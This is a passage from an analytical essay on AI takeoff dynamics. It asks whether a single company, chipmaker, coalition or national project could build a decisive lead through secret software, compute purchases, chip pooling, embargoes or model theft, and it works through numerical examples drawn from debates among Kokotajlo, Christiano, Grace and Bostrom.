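The dangerous case is the bottom row, where the leader uses what its rival sells and shares nothing in return. The gap then grows five times as fast as it does under complete secrecy. Both projects can use public innovations, so the gap depends only on the difference in private ones. The leader would stay ahead even if secrecy cost it most of its income, as long as it still made more than two innovations a year.

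Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had a serious mistake, because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of their acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both, the distance would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink a lot. Public progress acts like that wind. When a leader makes only a tenth of its own progress and gets the rest from public discoveries, faster progress automatically reduces its lead in time.

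Hardware that everyone can buy also gives the leader less time to use its advantage, without reducing the size of that advantage. Suppose two developers start out equal, and new chips and larger budgets quadruple the compute each has every year. The leader's secret software also doubles in efficiency each year, while the follower's improves by a factor of 1.5. Since both have the same compute, the leader's advantage grows only through software, by a factor of 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 a year, and reaches a factor of 2.4 after three years. The follower would then need about six months to reach the level the leader had at that point, compared with a little over two years if its compute stopped growing.

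Kokotajlo's original numbers also contain a mistake. He imagined a lead that narrows to six months and said this would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years. If progress is ten times as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years, far short of the 30 he considers decisive.

He still partly accepts the conclusion. He thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also doubts that the company would need to fight a government, since it might gain control of one by using its own AI to help with lobbying and activism.

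### Secret software on shared chips

Secret software is the easiest way for a company to pull ahead, because it doesn't require any supplier's agreement. Kokotajlo assumed that investors or a parent company could support a secretive project for about five years while it earned little. His example was DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. That assumption looks much weaker now. A project that spends $50 billion a year would need $250 billion to stay secret for five years, and considerably more to keep up with competitors whose spending was growing.

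But a developer can earn money from a model without giving away its methods. A company that buys an Nvidia chip can use it to train any model. A developer that rents out a model can keep the model on its own machines and sell only the answers. Competitors may learn something from the answers, and their engineers may work faster with the model's help, but they do not get the training method. Hanson's point that innovators sell access therefore applies to both chips and software, but access to software helps competitors much less.

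The main threat to the secret is that someone else will rediscover it. Competing developers have similar chips and staff, and once they see that something is possible, they have a strong reason to look for it. Suppose the leader has 20 secret methods and four rivals, and each rival has an even chance of rediscovering any given method within a year. The chance that at least one rival finds a given method that year is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 percent. On average, at least one rival would know each of half the methods within three months.

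This does not bring any single rival level with the leader. If the four rivals keep their discoveries to themselves, each has only about 10 of the 20 methods after a year, although together they have about 19. The leader is therefore safer when its rivals compete with one another as hard as with the leader.

### Turning revenue into chips

A developer with the best model can charge more for it, spend the income on chips, and use them to build an even better model. In a chip shortage, how far ahead the developer gets depends heavily on how suppliers divide the chips.

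Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a rival has 80, a ratio of 1.25. Because customers pay extra for the better model, the leader earns enough from each unit to buy 1.2 more, while the rival earns enough to buy one more. The leader therefore wants 120 new units and the rival wants 80. The table shows what they own a year later.

| Supply of new chips | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
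| 200 units, enough for both | 220 | 160 | 1.38 |
| 150 units, divided in proportion to spending | 190 | 140 | 1.36 |
| 150 units, leader served first | 220 | 110 | 2.00 |

A chip shortage slows the leader slightly if suppliers spread it evenly across buyers, because the chips already installed count for more. But if suppliers serve the leader first, its advantage grows more in one year than it would in four years of plentiful supply.

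Followers can spend more than their revenue, however, because investors and suppliers will lend to a company they expect to do well. They have lent a great deal to Anthropic. It had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but its data-centre commitments of almost $900 billion show that it can finance an attempt to catch up.

Epoch AI's estimates of growth in spending give a rough idea of how far one company could pull ahead. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI and have 1.6 times its compute by the end of 2028, which would not put it far ahead. Together, the two companies would need about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 18 percent, even if the world total grew 2.6-fold every year. Either company would be competing for chips with the richest companies in the world long before it could outspend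 everyone else.

Selling to customers also takes compute away from research. A developer may prefer research if it expects the contest to be decided soon, but will prefer revenue if it expects a long one.

### A state or merger that pools many developers' chips

A merger or a government could create a large lead in compute without any new chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The bottom row multiplies the 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation by the American share of AI compute, 72 percent.

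| Pooled project | H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 2.8 million | 1.6 times |
| The five leading developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 times |
| All AI compute in the United States | 11.5 million | 6.6 times |

Merging two developers would achieve little that one of them couldn't achieve by growing for a few months. A government that took over all American AI compute would have far more than any company, and no American developer would be left to compete with it.

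If the United States pooled its compute into one project, that project's rival would be China. ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is about a quarter of the American total. If China's compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach the current American total in about a year. China could also pool its compute before the United States does. Its project would then have 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, though many of its chips are weaker and part of the total is rented abroad.

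A national project would gain more from taking over private chips than from public money. One percent of annual US output is a little over $300 billion, while the five largest owners of AI compute together spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The US government could outspend everyone else on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but doing the same in AI would take an extraordinary effort.

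Taking over the chips would be disruptive too, because most of them serve customers, including much of American business. The chips are also spread across many data centres, and different kinds need different software.

The greatest danger for a national project may be how other countries react. If a government believes that the first country to perfect AI will gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals can reach the same conclusion. They might sabotage the project or attack its data centres before it succeeds. A company could perhaps work quietly, but a government could not seize 11 million chips in secret.

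Despite these obstacles, the sceptics find this kind of lead the easiest to believe in. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* records that Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. His doubts are about companies. Even a successful national project would not necessarily put a few people in charge. In a comment on her own post, Grace notes that the United States might have used its early nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do so.

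### A chipmaker that keeps its best chips

A chipmaker could use its chips for its own AI instead of selling them. Google already makes both chips and frontier models, and it has chosen to sell its best TPUs to competitors. Nvidia could withhold much more. Epoch AI expects it to make chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, while the whole world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If Nvidia kept all of that output, it would own roughly half of the world's AI compute.

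Nvidia could not afford to keep all its chips for itself. The chips it expects to sell in fiscal 2028 will cost about $204 billion to produce. At $40 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, they would fill 18.5 gigawatts of data centres, and the buildings, power supply and other equipment would cost another $460 billion or so. Nvidia would need roughly $670 billion in a year with no chips to sell and no operating income.

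It is much easier to imagine Nvidia keeping a smaller share of its chips. A tenth of its 2026 output equals 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Keeping that tenth would cost Nvidia about $42 billion in sales, less than half of what it returns to shareholders each year at its latest quarterly rate. But if OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, it would have about 7 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia would have only a third as much. Nvidia would need to keep about 30 percent of its output to match OpenAI and 90 percent to have three times as much compute.

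So a chipmaker such as Nvidia could enter the contest at little cost, but to dominate it, the company would have to give up most of its business. Its customers would notice and could order more from Google and AMD, and they would have good reason never to depend on Nvidia again. Governments would probably object too, since the United States already restricts exports of the same chips on national security grounds.

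### Coalitions of followers

Projects that are behind can respond to a leader by working together. Christiano expects this to happen even in wartime, when countries are least willing to share technology. Coalitions would keep growing and sharing until at most a handful of competing factions remained.

In Kokotajlo's model, rivals who form a coalition can use far more innovations than the leader. If four rivals each make 10 different innovations a year and share them only with one another, each can use 40, while the leader makes 12 of its own. The leader keeps up only if at least 70 percent of the coalition's innovations leak to it. If the coalition had two rivals, 40 percent would be enough.

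Leaks on that scale are possible, because a coalition has many more people who could leak its secrets than a single company does. Kokotajlo adds that sharing research is harder than arranging a trade embargo. He thinks AI progress comes largely from a few exceptional people talking face to face, and companies can't easily merge those conversations. He also points out that a coalition amounts to another project, so if it beat the leader, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage itself.

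Followers might find it easier to cut off the leader's supply of chips, as governments have tried to do to China. If a leader has four times as much compute as its closest rival when deliveries stop, and the rival's compute still grows fourfold a year, the rival catches up in one year. But an embargo works slowly and leaves the leader with the chips it already has. If the leader also has secret software that doubles in efficiency every six months, those gains fully offset the lost chips. Followers therefore have a strong defence in a shared supply chain if the lead takes years to build, but it gives them almost no protection if the lead takes only weeks.

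### Leaks and theft

Publishing innovations reduces a lead too. Bostrom suggested in a later paper that openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Developers that want to protect a lead will therefore tend to publish less, which gives their rivals more reason to steal their work.

Kokotajlo thinks theft will not keep pace with AI progress. The people who steal secrets and the organisations that guard them would still work at roughly human speed, even if research went 10 to 100 times as fast. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

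If a follower makes no progress of its own, steals the leader's latest software once a year, and needs three months to put it to use, it will be three months behind when it first runs each stolen version and 15 months behind just before the next one is ready. If AI research becomes ten times as fast while the thefts stay annual, those 15 months will contain as much progress as 150 months did before.

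Stolen AI may be much quicker to use than stolen bomb designs. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium, while someone who steals a finished model needs only chips to run it. Bostrom argued that even a project closely watching its rival might take months to change its approach. A commenter under Grace's post asked why a government with access to the leader's code could not run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

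That is less of an obstacle when the leader and the thief both use Nvidia's chips, because the thief can use the stolen model immediately. A model written for a private chip such as OpenAI's Jalapeño might take considerable work to adapt to other hardware. A developer worried about theft therefore has a reason to design its own chip, even if it is no better than Nvidia's.

Governments can also take a company's assets openly. Christiano thinks a firm that came to dominate the economy through AI would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to seize anyone else's without serious consequences. He makes an exception for cases where capability jumps too quickly for the government to act.
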